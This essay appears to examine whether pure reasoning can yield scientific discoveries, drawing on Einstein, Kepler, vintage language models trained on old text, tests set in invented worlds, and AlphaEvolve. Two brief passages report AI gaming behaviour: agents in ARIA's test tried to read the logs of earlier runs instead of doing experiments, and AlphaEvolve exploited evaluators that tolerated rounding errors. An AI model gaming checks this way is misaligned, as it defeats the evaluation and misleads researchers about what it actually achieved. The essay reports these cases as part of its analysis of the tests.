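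Historians disagree about what guided Einstein in the final weeks of his work on general relativity. In Norton's account, following the mathematics brought him quickly to the answer. Einstein later said the same, but Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, call his claims "highly misleading". They argue that he kept most of the framework of his 1913 theory and changed its definition of the gravitational field, though they admit that no conclusive evidence shows which step came first. On either account, he had considered equations very close to the right ones three years earlier and rejected them by mistake. Much of the mathematics was in a published paper that few physicists had read. A better reasoner with the same evidence might have finished the theory by 1913, which strongly supports the view that greater intelligence can lead to discoveries without new evidence.

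### Einstein's search for a unified theory

In 1912 Einstein dismissed a rival's theory of gravity as based only on mathematical beauty. In a 1933 lecture at Oxford, he said that "nature is the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". Norton attributes the change mainly to Einstein's experience with general relativity. By 1933 Einstein was looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and he continued until his death in 1955.

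About 1,800 pages of Einstein's calculations from those decades survive. Sauer (2019), in *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory*, describes an early attempt that set a pattern. On a ship home from Japan in January 1923, Einstein wrote a paper on a new idea, found a mistake four days later, filled 20 pages with calculations and revised the paper within two weeks. He later tried semivectors, which, according to *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist* (2020), he considered the simplest possible fields after vectors. He hoped they would explain the electron and proton. He also tried a geometry called distant parallelism and, according to *Field equations in teleparallel spacetime*, apparently never returned to it after dropping it.

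*Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) blames Einstein's later failure to unite gravity with electromagnetism on his use of mathematical beauty as a guide. He also had less evidence to guide him. In 1912, while working on general relativity, he had firm physical requirements to meet and a known discrepancy to check the result against, but his later theories had few such checks. In the 1930s physicists learned that two further forces act inside the atomic nucleus, so a theory uniting only gravity and electromagnetism would have left out half of the known forces. Einstein's age and his distance from younger physicists may also have contributed, but it is hard to argue that he failed for lack of intelligence.

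Einstein's own accounts also make his successes look more like the work of pure thought than they were. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (Giacomini, 2026) examines how Einstein later described the origins of special relativity. He mentioned Lorentz mostly as a name attached to a set of equations and said almost nothing about the research that led to them. Several of these accounts omit Henri Poincaré, who worked on the relativity principle before 1905. In 1949 Einstein wrote that he had developed his early theory of heat without knowing Ludwig Boltzmann's work, although his letters show that he had read it enthusiastically. Anyone who relies on such accounts will underestimate how much a lone reasoner needs from other people.

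### The dispute about string theory

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings and combines gravity with quantum mechanics. Its most distinctive effects would probably appear only at energies around a thousand trillion times higher than those of CERN's collider. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (van Dongen, 2021) describes a dispute over whether physicists can have good reason to believe string theory without testing it.

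The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks physicists can have good reason to trust string theory before experiments confirm it, and the Nobel laureate David Gross supports him. Dawid argues that physicists have searched hard for a satisfactory alternative without finding one, and that the theory explains things it was not designed to explain, such as the entropy of black holes. He adds that physicists trusted some earlier theories for similar reasons before experiments confirmed them.

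A failed search for alternatives to a theory is stronger evidence that none exist when the searchers are better at finding them. Suppose string theory is equally likely to have no workable rivals or several. If physicists would find a rival 80 per cent of the time when any existed, failing to find one raises the chance that there are none from 50 to 83 per cent. If they would find one only 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to just 53 per cent. A far better reasoner could therefore learn more from failing to find a rival, but having no rivals would not make string theory true.

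Critics think this is a poor substitute for testing. The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk want physicists to keep requiring theories to be testable. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that, without data, fashion, citations and funding influence which theories survive. CERN has found no sign of supersymmetry, an important part of string theory, but theorists can adjust it so that the missing particles are beyond the reach of experiments.

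van Dongen finds problems on both sides. Einstein was checking general relativity against Mercury's orbit as he developed it, so it is a poor example of a theory that physicists trusted before testing. But a strict rule about testability would also have excluded Copernicus's Sun-centred system of 1543, because nobody could test it properly until Galileo saw the phases of Venus in 1610. The case of Copernicus is a good argument for letting people work on an untested theory, but a weaker one for believing it.

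String theory has already had successes in mathematics, where proof can take the place of experiment. In 1991 physicists used it to predict that a certain six-dimensional shape contains 317,206,375 curves of a particular kind. Two mathematicians had calculated a different number, but got the physicists' answer after fixing an error in their computer program.

### When the observations came first

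Johannes Kepler based his first theory of the planets, published in 1596, almost entirely on reasoning. There were six known planets and five regular solids, such as the cube, so he proposed that the solids fitted exactly into the five gaps between the planets' spheres. The distances did not quite match, and astronomers later found more planets.

A few years later Kepler gained access to the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had measured the planets' positions for decades to within about two arcminutes. Kepler's best model with a circular orbit was wrong about Mars's position by up to eight arcminutes. Older observations were often that inaccurate, so they would have given him no reason to reject the circle. Mars's orbit is an ellipse only 0.4 per cent longer than it is wide. Kepler needed exceptional persistence to find it, but he could not have done so without Tycho's measurements.

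Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace also began with years of observation. Darwin spent five years travelling on the *Beagle*, and Wallace collected animals in the Amazon and then in Southeast Asia. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and Wallace in 1858, each after considering the economist Thomas Malthus's argument that populations tend to outgrow their food. Both had also read the geologist Charles Lyell, who argued that slow processes had shaped the Earth over immense periods. They therefore had similar observations and the same two ideas from other fields.

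### Multiple discoveries

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that such coincidences are normal. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. He thought most discoveries would be made more than once if scientists did not stop working on a problem when someone else published the answer.

If discoveries depended only on rare flashes of genius, people would seldom make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Suppose two people each have the same idea at a random moment in a century. The chance that they have it within two years of each other is about 4 per cent. Near-simultaneous discoveries are easier to explain if an idea becomes possible only when certain observations, instruments and concepts are available, and many people then have access to these at the same time.

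In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out that chance could explain much of the pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. The table compares the expected result with Merton's cases.

| People reaching for the same apple, or making the same discovery | Apples expected | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
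| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four or more | 19 | 34 |

The agreement is close, but it does not prove that discovery works this way. If it does, more than a third of the discoveries within reach are missed in each round, which would support the reasoning view. Merton's cases also include more discoveries made by four or more people than chance predicts, which suggests that some ideas were much easier to find than others. The harder ones would be missed even more often.

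Merton also found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. He concluded that a genius does alone what would otherwise take several scientists. A superhuman reasoner might do the same on a larger scale and bring many discoveries forward by a few years. But multiple discoveries show only that people of similar ability tend to take the next step at about the same time, not how many steps ahead a much better mind could go.

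It is also difficult to tell whether two discoveries were independent. Einstein's first paper on statistical mechanics, in June 1902, closely resembled a book Josiah Willard Gibbs had published a few months earlier. Einstein said he had not known about the book. Giacomini found that the university library in Basel had received a copy on 10 April, and concluded that Einstein could have seen it, although there is no evidence that he did.

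### Ideas that came late

Some ideas came long after people seem to have had everything they needed to find them. Gamblers played dice for thousands of years before Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out, in letters in 1654, how to divide the stakes fairly when a game stops early. The solution requires no new observation and very little arithmetic. Suppose the first player to win three coin tosses takes the money, and the game stops with one player leading two to one. The leader had a one-in-two chance of winning on the next toss and a one-in-four chance of losing it and winning the one after, so should get three-quarters of the money.

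In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised an objection to Darwin's theory. He argued that if offspring are a blend of their parents, useful differences will disappear before selection can act on them. Random mating with perfect blending halves the variance in each generation, so less than a thousandth would remain after ten. Gregor Mendel had answered the objection a year earlier by publishing experiments with peas, which showed that inherited factors pass on unblended, but biologists largely ignored his paper until 1900. In 1908 Godfrey Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently showed with a few lines of algebra that Mendel's rules preserve variation.

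The table compares the dates of several discoveries with those of the observations behind them.

| Discovery | Last important observation | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Position of Neptune, 1846 | Uranus, 1845 | 1 |
| Darwin's idea of natural selection, 1838 | End of the *Beagle* voyage, 1836 | 2 |
| Kepler's ellipse for Mars, 1605 | Tycho's last measurements, 1601 | 4 |
| General relativity, 1915 | Newcomb's figure for Mercury, 1882 | 33 |
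| Hardy and Weinberg's result, 1908 | Mendel's peas, published 1866 | 42 |
| Mathematics of chance, 1654 | Dice games, in antiquity | Thousands |

Short gaps between evidence and theory favour the view that evidence was the main limit, while long gaps favour the view that reasoning was, but choosing the dates partly depends on judgement. General relativity also needed special relativity and the mathematics of 1901, neither of which existed in 1882, so a mind confined to the records of that year would have had to invent both.

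### The missing failures

Most lists of great discoveries suffer from survivorship bias, because they leave out the attempts that failed. If physicists propose a hundred elegant theories and five turn out to be right, textbooks will describe those five, and students may conclude that elegance is a reliable guide. Djajadikerta gives the example of J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, in which electrons were scattered through a ball of positive charge. The model was simple and fitted what physicists knew at the time, but it was wrong.

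Lists of ideas that came late have the opposite bias, since they include only ideas that somebody eventually had. They cannot include a principle that anyone could have derived since 1900 but that nobody has thought of. Historians therefore cannot say how often pure reasoning succeeds or how much it has missed. When the reasoner is an AI system, researchers can record every failure, including in the test Shalyt and colleagues discuss, where the system is given only the physics known before general relativity.

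## Tests of whether AI can find laws from limited evidence

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test at a summit in New Delhi. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 journals had published both the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and the mathematics Einstein needed, so a failure would be hard to blame on missing observations.

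A fuller version of such an "Einstein test" would have a committee of experts choose the discovery without warning the system's builders, and collect everything known before that discovery. They would also describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve. The system would pass if its theory was mathematically equivalent to the historical one, or better.

These rules also let the system ask for experiments. The experts would look up the results, or do the experiments themselves if scientists of the time could have done them. The test therefore measures intelligence combined with access to a laboratory. To test intelligence alone, the experts would have to refuse any request that the old records could not answer.

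### Models that have read only old text

Today's language models cannot take the test, because they have already read about relativity. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work. The alternative is a vintage language model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date.

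The programmer Michael Hla trained a language model called GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given the results of famous experiments, it could write that light consists of definite amounts of energy, and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region. Einstein published the first idea in 1905 and the second in 1907. Hla cautioned that the model was too small to reason meaningfully. Stating the second idea correctly still falls far short of general relativity, whose equations took Einstein another eight years to find.

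Two larger models followed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and draws on a collection of 54 billion tokens that ends in 1913. Both teams mention the relativity test as a possible use for such models, but neither reports a result.

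Luo and colleagues did give the vintage models multiple-choice science questions of the kind children answer at school. Guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% |

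GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder questions. A model at that level is unlikely to have worked out why light should come in packets, so its remarks about light probably came more from the prompts than from reasoning.

Levine and colleagues tried a task that is easier to mark, writing computer programs, because an automatic test can decide whether a program works. They showed vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models succeeded only at one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie saw a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better but were still far behind models trained on the web.

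### Later knowledge that slips in

If one token in a million in TypewriterLM's collection came from after 1913, the collection would contain 54,000 such tokens, or roughly 40,000 words, which is about the length of a short book on relativity.

Luo and colleagues tried hard to keep knowledge of events after 1913 out of TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and restricted the answers in the model's conversational training to words from the old documents. They then asked about more than a thousand later events. One version of the model gave correct details and the right year for about one of them, and correct details alone for about seven. Its answers showed knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example. Later volumes of some journals had passed the date check because the library filed them under the year the journal began.

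The small number of slips offers limited reassurance, because the same version could give details and dates for only 6 per cent of the events before 1913. Its training text may therefore have covered many later events that it could not recall either. Talkie could state that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933 and give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

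Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned this from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Levine and colleagues first taught Talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to grade its answers. An earlier version of Talkie wrote in lists after this grading, like a modern chatbot. If a grader trained on modern physics gives higher scores to answers that fit relativity, it can move a model towards relativity even if the model's training texts never mention it.

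### Clues in the question

A prompt can reveal much of the answer by including only the relevant evidence. Suppose physicists in 1911 had a thousand unexplained results, and only three mattered for the new theory. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from a thousand, so a prompt that mentions only those three supplies about 27 bits of information. By Yudkowsky's estimate, that is enough to find a hypothesis worth testing.

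It is hard to test a model whose training data ends in 1900 without giving it clues. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light does not give more energy to the electrons it knocks out of metal, which became a central piece of evidence for light quanta. Someone has to tell the model about this result, and selecting it is already a clue, because it was one of the experiments that mattered most.

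Choosing among the model's answers adds more information. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of containing a phrase that resembles Einstein's idea, someone who reads a hundred answers has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such phrase. A fair test would fix the prompts in advance and report every answer. It could also include misleading hints that an unseen planet, Vulcan, is disturbing Mercury's orbit. If the model's answers supported Vulcan as readily as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, their agreement with Einstein would be weak evidence that the model can find laws.

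### Why a failure would prove little

A vintage model that derived general relativity without leaks or clues would be very strong evidence for the reasoning view. A failure would be much harder to interpret because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cut-off date.

Levine and colleagues came closest to separating these effects. They trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computing as Talkie, but on modern text from the web. Talkie scored lower on average, but the gap shrank by about half when the team removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic, and the team thinks much of the remaining gap comes from bad scans and the subjects that old books cover.

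In a controlled comparison, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30 per cent as efficient as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent. Equations are probably harder for scanning software to read than prose, so the material that matters most for relativity may be the worst transcribed.

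Much of that material is also missing from the collections. TypewriterLM's collection is entirely in English, with nearly 98 per cent from books in Harvard's library and only 0.13 per cent from a collection of scientific papers. Einstein wrote in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their mathematics in French in 1901. The model may have had less of the relevant evidence than Einstein's friend Grossmann could find in a Zurich library.

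The style of a test also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in old-fashioned prose, GPT-1900's score rose from 32 to 36 per cent, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Tests in modern English therefore understate what vintage models can do, but this explains only part of the gap between them and modern models.

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, shows the same trade-off. At present, the models that contain the most information about the past also contain information about later events. The basic version of Talkie was the best model at judging which answers are likely to come from the period. But when models had to write their own answers, its conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

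Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but far behind today's best models. Current methods may not be able to produce a strong reasoner from old text alone. Developers might get around this by training a model to reason on puzzles and proofs that a mathematician of 1911 could have written, since these need not contain any later physics.

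### Worlds with invented laws

Another way to stop a model from remembering the answer is to invent a world with different laws of nature, which lets researchers test the strongest current models. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three such models short lists of observations in everyday language and asked for the smallest set of rules that explained the observations. The models could not do experiments, so this is close to a test of intelligence alone.

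In one world, a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration. The models read 12 observations, including one of a block that moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, a top's spin rate and the size of an orbit.

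After proposing rules, each model had to restate them precisely and use them to predict new cases. One failure at any stage failed the whole attempt. The table shows how many of five attempts found acceptable rules, then how many passed every stage.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push sets the speed | 5, then 3 | 5, then 2 | 1, then 1 |
| Aristotle's physics | 4, then 2 | 5, then 4 | 1, then 0 |
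| Decay World | 4, then 0 | 2, then 0 | 1, then 0 |

With so few attempts, a difference of one or two between models means little. The first numbers are more favourable to the models than the overall pass rates. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the rules and predicted new cases correctly every time. It failed three times there because its rule lists were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini usually failed because it reverted to Newton's law, which it had learned in training.

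Decay World is the most relevant of the three because its rule is a small cross-domain principle. Four of the eight failures to find the rules came from missing the requirement that every system shrinks at the same rate. In those attempts, the model could describe how a spring, a cup and a top each ran down but did not identify the single rate they shared. A search for shared principles depends on that step, and here the models had all the evidence on one page. Claude, however, identified the shared rate in four out of five attempts.

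Applying the rule was harder. Of 60 numerical predictions in Decay World, 37 were right, 23 had the right direction but the wrong amount, and none had the wrong direction. The models' usual mistake was to apply ordinary physics, which Decay World does not follow, and assume that some hidden energy was draining away. A spring that starts with a swing of 20 centimetres should be down to 7.3 centimetres after 100 seconds. If its energy fell by 1 per cent a second instead, the swing would still be 12.1 centimetres, because a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing.

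Some of the failures resulted more from the marking than from poor reasoning. Zhang banned words such as "friction" and "energy", and a model failed if it used one even to say that the idea did not apply. In Aristotle's world, one attempt failed because Claude predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum instead of rejecting the vacuum as impossible. Everyday observations hardly settle whether a vacuum is possible, so a careful reasoner could explain all of them and still give the wrong answer. Two language models did most of the marking, and a person reviewed their disagreements when there were too many.

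Zhang also asked each model to check its own work for mistakes. In every world, the model reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one. A mind that cannot run experiments depends heavily on catching its own errors, so this is a serious weakness for the reasoning view, at least where no automatic checker is available.

### Experiments in a simulated laboratory

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which the AI does its own experiments. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, built a system called Albert in which separate copies of a language model propose hypotheses, choose which to test and run simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules.

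Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five, and some rules were not found by any model. ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so that future models cannot learn them in training, but outsiders therefore cannot judge how hard the rules are.

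ARIA reports each model's best run out of three and does not deduct marks for false rules. A model that finds every rule in one run out of five would get full marks nearly half the time. A scientist without the answers would not know which run to trust, and would have to test the false rules as well as the true ones.

Newer models scored much higher than those from a year earlier in the same worlds with the same instruments. That suggests weak reasoning had limited the older models, which supports the reasoning view. However, the newer models may also have done more or better experiments, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done with a fixed set of results. ARIA could test this by giving one model's experimental records to another model that has no instruments.

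A second test, Alloy, is about interacting processes. Albert has to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and each experiment lowers its score. The compounds affect one another in unexpected ways, and there are 780 possible pairs. These effects follow no known chemistry, so nobody could work them out by reasoning alone. Good reasoning can only help Albert choose mixtures that reveal a lot at once. ARIA ran each version of Albert 50 times and found that letting it write its own programs or keep notes on strategy brought surprisingly little improvement. In some runs, Albert got stuck for a long time repairing its own programs.

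Even tests set in invented worlds can leak information. In early runs, agents that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes tried to read them instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing what force kept it in orbit. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a modern version of this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a neural network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed.

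Under Newton's law, gravitational force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues instead got a complicated formula with no physical meaning, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The network had apparently learned many local rules of thumb that predicted orbits well, rather than one law that explained them all.

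Accurate predictions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Suppose someone predicts the Earth's position an hour from now by assuming that it will repeat the last hour's movement. The Earth travels about 107,000 kilometres in an hour, and the prediction will be wrong by only about 77 kilometres. This method gets more than 99.9 per cent of the movement right with no knowledge of gravity. Only the small remaining error reflects the law of gravity, and a network can largely ignore that error and still get a high score.

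Vafa and colleagues tested a network that was not designed to look for short formulas, so another machine might still find Newton's law in such data. As with the searches in the No Free Lunch theorem, success depends partly on what structure the method assumes. But their finding is a reason for caution about cross-domain principles, because a system that predicts well in both physics and biology may have learned separate shortcuts for each, with nothing in common to extract.

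### A program that looks for optimisation laws

OptScientist, the program that Ma and colleagues released in October 2026, assumes that outcomes maximise some quantity. It searches for that quantity using data about circumstances and outcomes, such as the supply of a resource and how someone divided it.

The program works in two stages. First, a neural network scores every possible outcome and adjusts its scores until the outcomes that happened rank above the alternatives. The network's last layer has a fixed form, with an objective and, if needed, penalties for breaking constraints. Second, the program freezes the network and searches for short formulas that reproduce each part. If several fit almost equally well, it keeps the simplest.

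To test OptScientist, Ma and colleagues turned 99 physics equations into optimisation problems. For each equation, they picked one variable and assumed that its value is chosen to make the equation's result as large as possible, with some random variation. For example, one equation gives the flow of heat through a slab as the temperature difference divided by the thickness. If thickness is the chosen variable and the temperature difference is positive, the data will contain mostly thin slabs. OptScientist is given only the data and has to work backwards to the equation.

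The program succeeded on 88 of the 99 problems when there were five options, and on 78 when the choice could take any value in a range. Adding small errors to the training data changed these results to 92 and 76. Ma and colleagues give the success rate as over 80 per cent, which is true of the five-option version but slightly too high for the other. This part of the work used no language model, so the program could not have copied the equations from a textbook.

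Success here means ranking the options correctly, which is easier than finding the right formula. If the true objective is 1/r², then 1/r ranks every distance in the same order, so a program could get a perfect score without discovering an inverse-square law. Ma and colleagues partly address this by comparing how often each option should occur, and report that the frequencies given by the recovered formulas are close to the true ones.

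OptScientist also found a law for real choices between gambles, which is that people prefer the option with the higher immediate reward, dislike switching from their previous choice, and are drawn to an option that would have paid well last time. This law has five adjustable numbers and predicted 82.9 per cent of new choices, about as many as models with thousands. For central-bank decisions, the program's law was correct about 78.6 per cent of the time, against 70.5 for the best competing method that used a language model. The program's scores on that task are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test may have covered as few as 14 quarters. The competing methods' language model was also fairly small.

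#### What the program is told in advance

OptScientist cannot discover that a system optimises something, because it assumes this from the start. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it will probably fail when the true process is far from an optimisation. Its success on the 99 problems is also not evidence that nature optimises anything in them, since heat does not determine the thickness of a real wall.

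Even when a system does optimise, its choices may not reveal what it is optimising. Take the two processes that share a resource, with outputs of 12x − x² and 8y − y². If the supply is R units, their total output is

−2(x − (R + 2)/2)² + a part that depends only on R.

The best amount for process A is therefore half the supply plus one, which gives 4 units out of 6 and 5 out of 8. Someone who saw only the chosen divisions could conclude that the manager was aiming for a fixed target and did not care about output. Both laws rank every division identically, so no amount of reasoning about those records could distinguish them. An observer could distinguish them by measuring the outputs or by watching what happens when one process changes. OptScientist's law for central banks has the same target-seeking form.

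The program also treats each problem separately. To establish a cross-domain principle, it would have to compare its 99 formulas and use what they have in common to predict something new.

### Whether language models can make Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) that language models lack the ability that matters most, which is jumping from experience to new basic assumptions. He starts from a 1952 letter in which Einstein described science as a cycle. A scientist jumps from experience to a few basic assumptions, deduces their consequences, and checks these against experience. The scientist has to guess the assumptions because they can't be logically derived from experience.

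Zahavy accepts that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but he thinks they cannot do abduction, which means inventing a new explanation. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had few unexplained observations to work with. Einstein began by imagining that a man falling from a roof would not feel his own weight. Zahavy thinks a machine would need a realistic internal model of the physical world in which it could try out such thought experiments.

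Vafa and colleagues' network fits this argument well, since it found patterns without finding the law. So do the 23 wrong amounts in Decay World, where the models fell back on an explanation they already knew. But GPT-5.5 found rules that contradict Newton's in all five attempts at the first of Zhang's worlds, so the broader claim that language models cannot propose laws that contradict their training is false.

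Zahavy could reply that this was a small jump. An observation that a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it is already close to the rule, and the models' instructions included the fact that a small set of rules existed. Nobody gave Einstein a list of 12 relevant facts or told him that they had a single explanation. The algorithms that appear to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis also required invention, but within mathematics whose rules were already fixed. In none of these results does a model invent a basic new concept, such as curved space and time, to explain familiar facts.

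Zahavy's remedy is more doubtful than his diagnosis. Albert could experiment freely in simulated worlds but still missed some rules in three of them. A simulation based on Newton's laws would show a falling man floating beside his tools, but physicists already knew that. Einstein's contribution was to build a theory on this fact, and a simulator doesn't show which familiar facts are worth building a theory on.

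## What AI search systems have found so far

Nearly everything AI systems have discovered answers a question people had already asked. Many answers solve a single problem, while some are methods that work on many problems, as simulated annealing does. Principles are rarer because they must explain why a solution or method works and predict where it will fail. A computer can score a solution in a fraction of a second and test a method on a thousand problems, but writing a program that scores an explanation is much harder.

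### Programs that improve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known AI search system. Its predecessor, FunSearch, also used a language model, and in 2023 it improved on the best known solution to a puzzle related to the card game Set.

To use AlphaEvolve, a user writes a working program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator that scores each version. The system then repeatedly takes a few earlier programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for a language model. The model generates changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores the new version. The database keeps the highest-scoring programs, along with some unusual, lower-scoring ones that may help the search escape a local optimum.

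Suppose processes A and B share six units of a resource, and the task is to find the best split. A first program that divides the units equally scores 42. The model might then write a version that gives A four units and B two, which scores 44, and later versions would build on that. But if A harms B in a way the evaluator doesn't measure, AlphaEvolve could not discover it.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches for such methods. A method can be checked with algebra, so the evaluator needed no data from the outside world.

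AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, but mathematicians soon found a version that doesn't. A method with only 46 multiplications had existed since 1970, but it works only if a × b equals b × a, which is not generally true when a and b are themselves matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods don't require this, so a computer can use them on a large grid by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. The discovery is a better solution to one problem, but it doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or show whether 47 would be.

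Another result is about interacting processes. Google's data centres run many jobs on each machine, and a machine that runs out of memory can't use its spare processing power. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule to decide which machine should take each new job, and its evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule chooses the machine with the smallest value of

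c + m + m/c + c/m.

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores 3, and one with 4 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores 3.25, so the rule assigns the job to the first machine, which has the lower score. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

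The reason AlphaEvolve's rule works is clear from its formula. It sends each job to a machine whose free resources are in similar proportions to the job's needs, so less of either resource is wasted. Engineers had used related rules before, so AlphaEvolve improved a known idea for one company's workload. The evidence for the improvement came from the records in the simulator.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. In one mode, it wrote programs that searched for a good answer to a single case. In another, it had to write one program that gave good answers for every size of the problem, which is closer to finding a general method. Its results on Nikodym sets, a type of point set, led Terence Tao to work out better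 constructions by hand.

The four mathematicians also found that AlphaEvolve exploited weak evaluators. If an evaluator accepted small rounding errors, the system could find a useless arrangement that scored well only because of them. Expert advice in the prompt usually improved the results. AlphaEvolve therefore needed people to choose the problem, write a reliable evaluator and often suggest where to look.

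Later systems are designed to get more from each evaluation. ShinkaEvolve (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2026) found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after testing about 150 programs. SeaEvo (Luo and colleagues, 2026) evolves search strategies as well as code. Both systems make the search more efficient but still depend on an evaluator.

### A learning rule that works on unseen games

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, using rewards such as points in a game. A learning rule determines how the program changes after each experience. People designed the standard rules by hand over several decades. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule found by a computer.

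The system had two nested loops. In the inner loop, many programs played games and learned according to a rule that a neural network computed. In the outer loop, the system adjusted that network so that the programs would earn more points. The rule also made the programs predict quantities whose meaning the researchers did not specify.

The system found its first rule using 57 Atari games, and the rule did better on those games than the leading rules designed by people. Games that had played no part in the search were a harder test. The rule also beat the hand-designed ones on 16 of these, a set called ProcGen. On another, a complicated dungeon game called NetHack, its score would have taken third place in a 2021 contest with more than 40 teams. A second version, developed from 103 games and other tasks, did better still on some unseen ones.

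This is much better evidence of a general method than a record on one problem. But all the tests were computer games, and the rule exists only as the numbers inside a neural network. Unlike the multiplicative weights algorithm, it has no proven guarantee of good results. When the researchers analysed it, they found that its predictions often anticipated large rewards. They also found that it used later predictions to correct earlier ones, a technique people had used since the 1980s.

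### Principles about molecules, proteins and genes

*Principia* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which a language model writes general principles during a search and uses them to choose its next steps. The system first compares two similar molecules and their test results. If one damages DNA and the other doesn't, the model suggests which structural difference is responsible. The system then groups similar molecules, and the model writes one principle for each group, based on what its suggestions for those molecules have in common. The system uses these principles to make predictions or design new molecules, and revises any that the results contradict.

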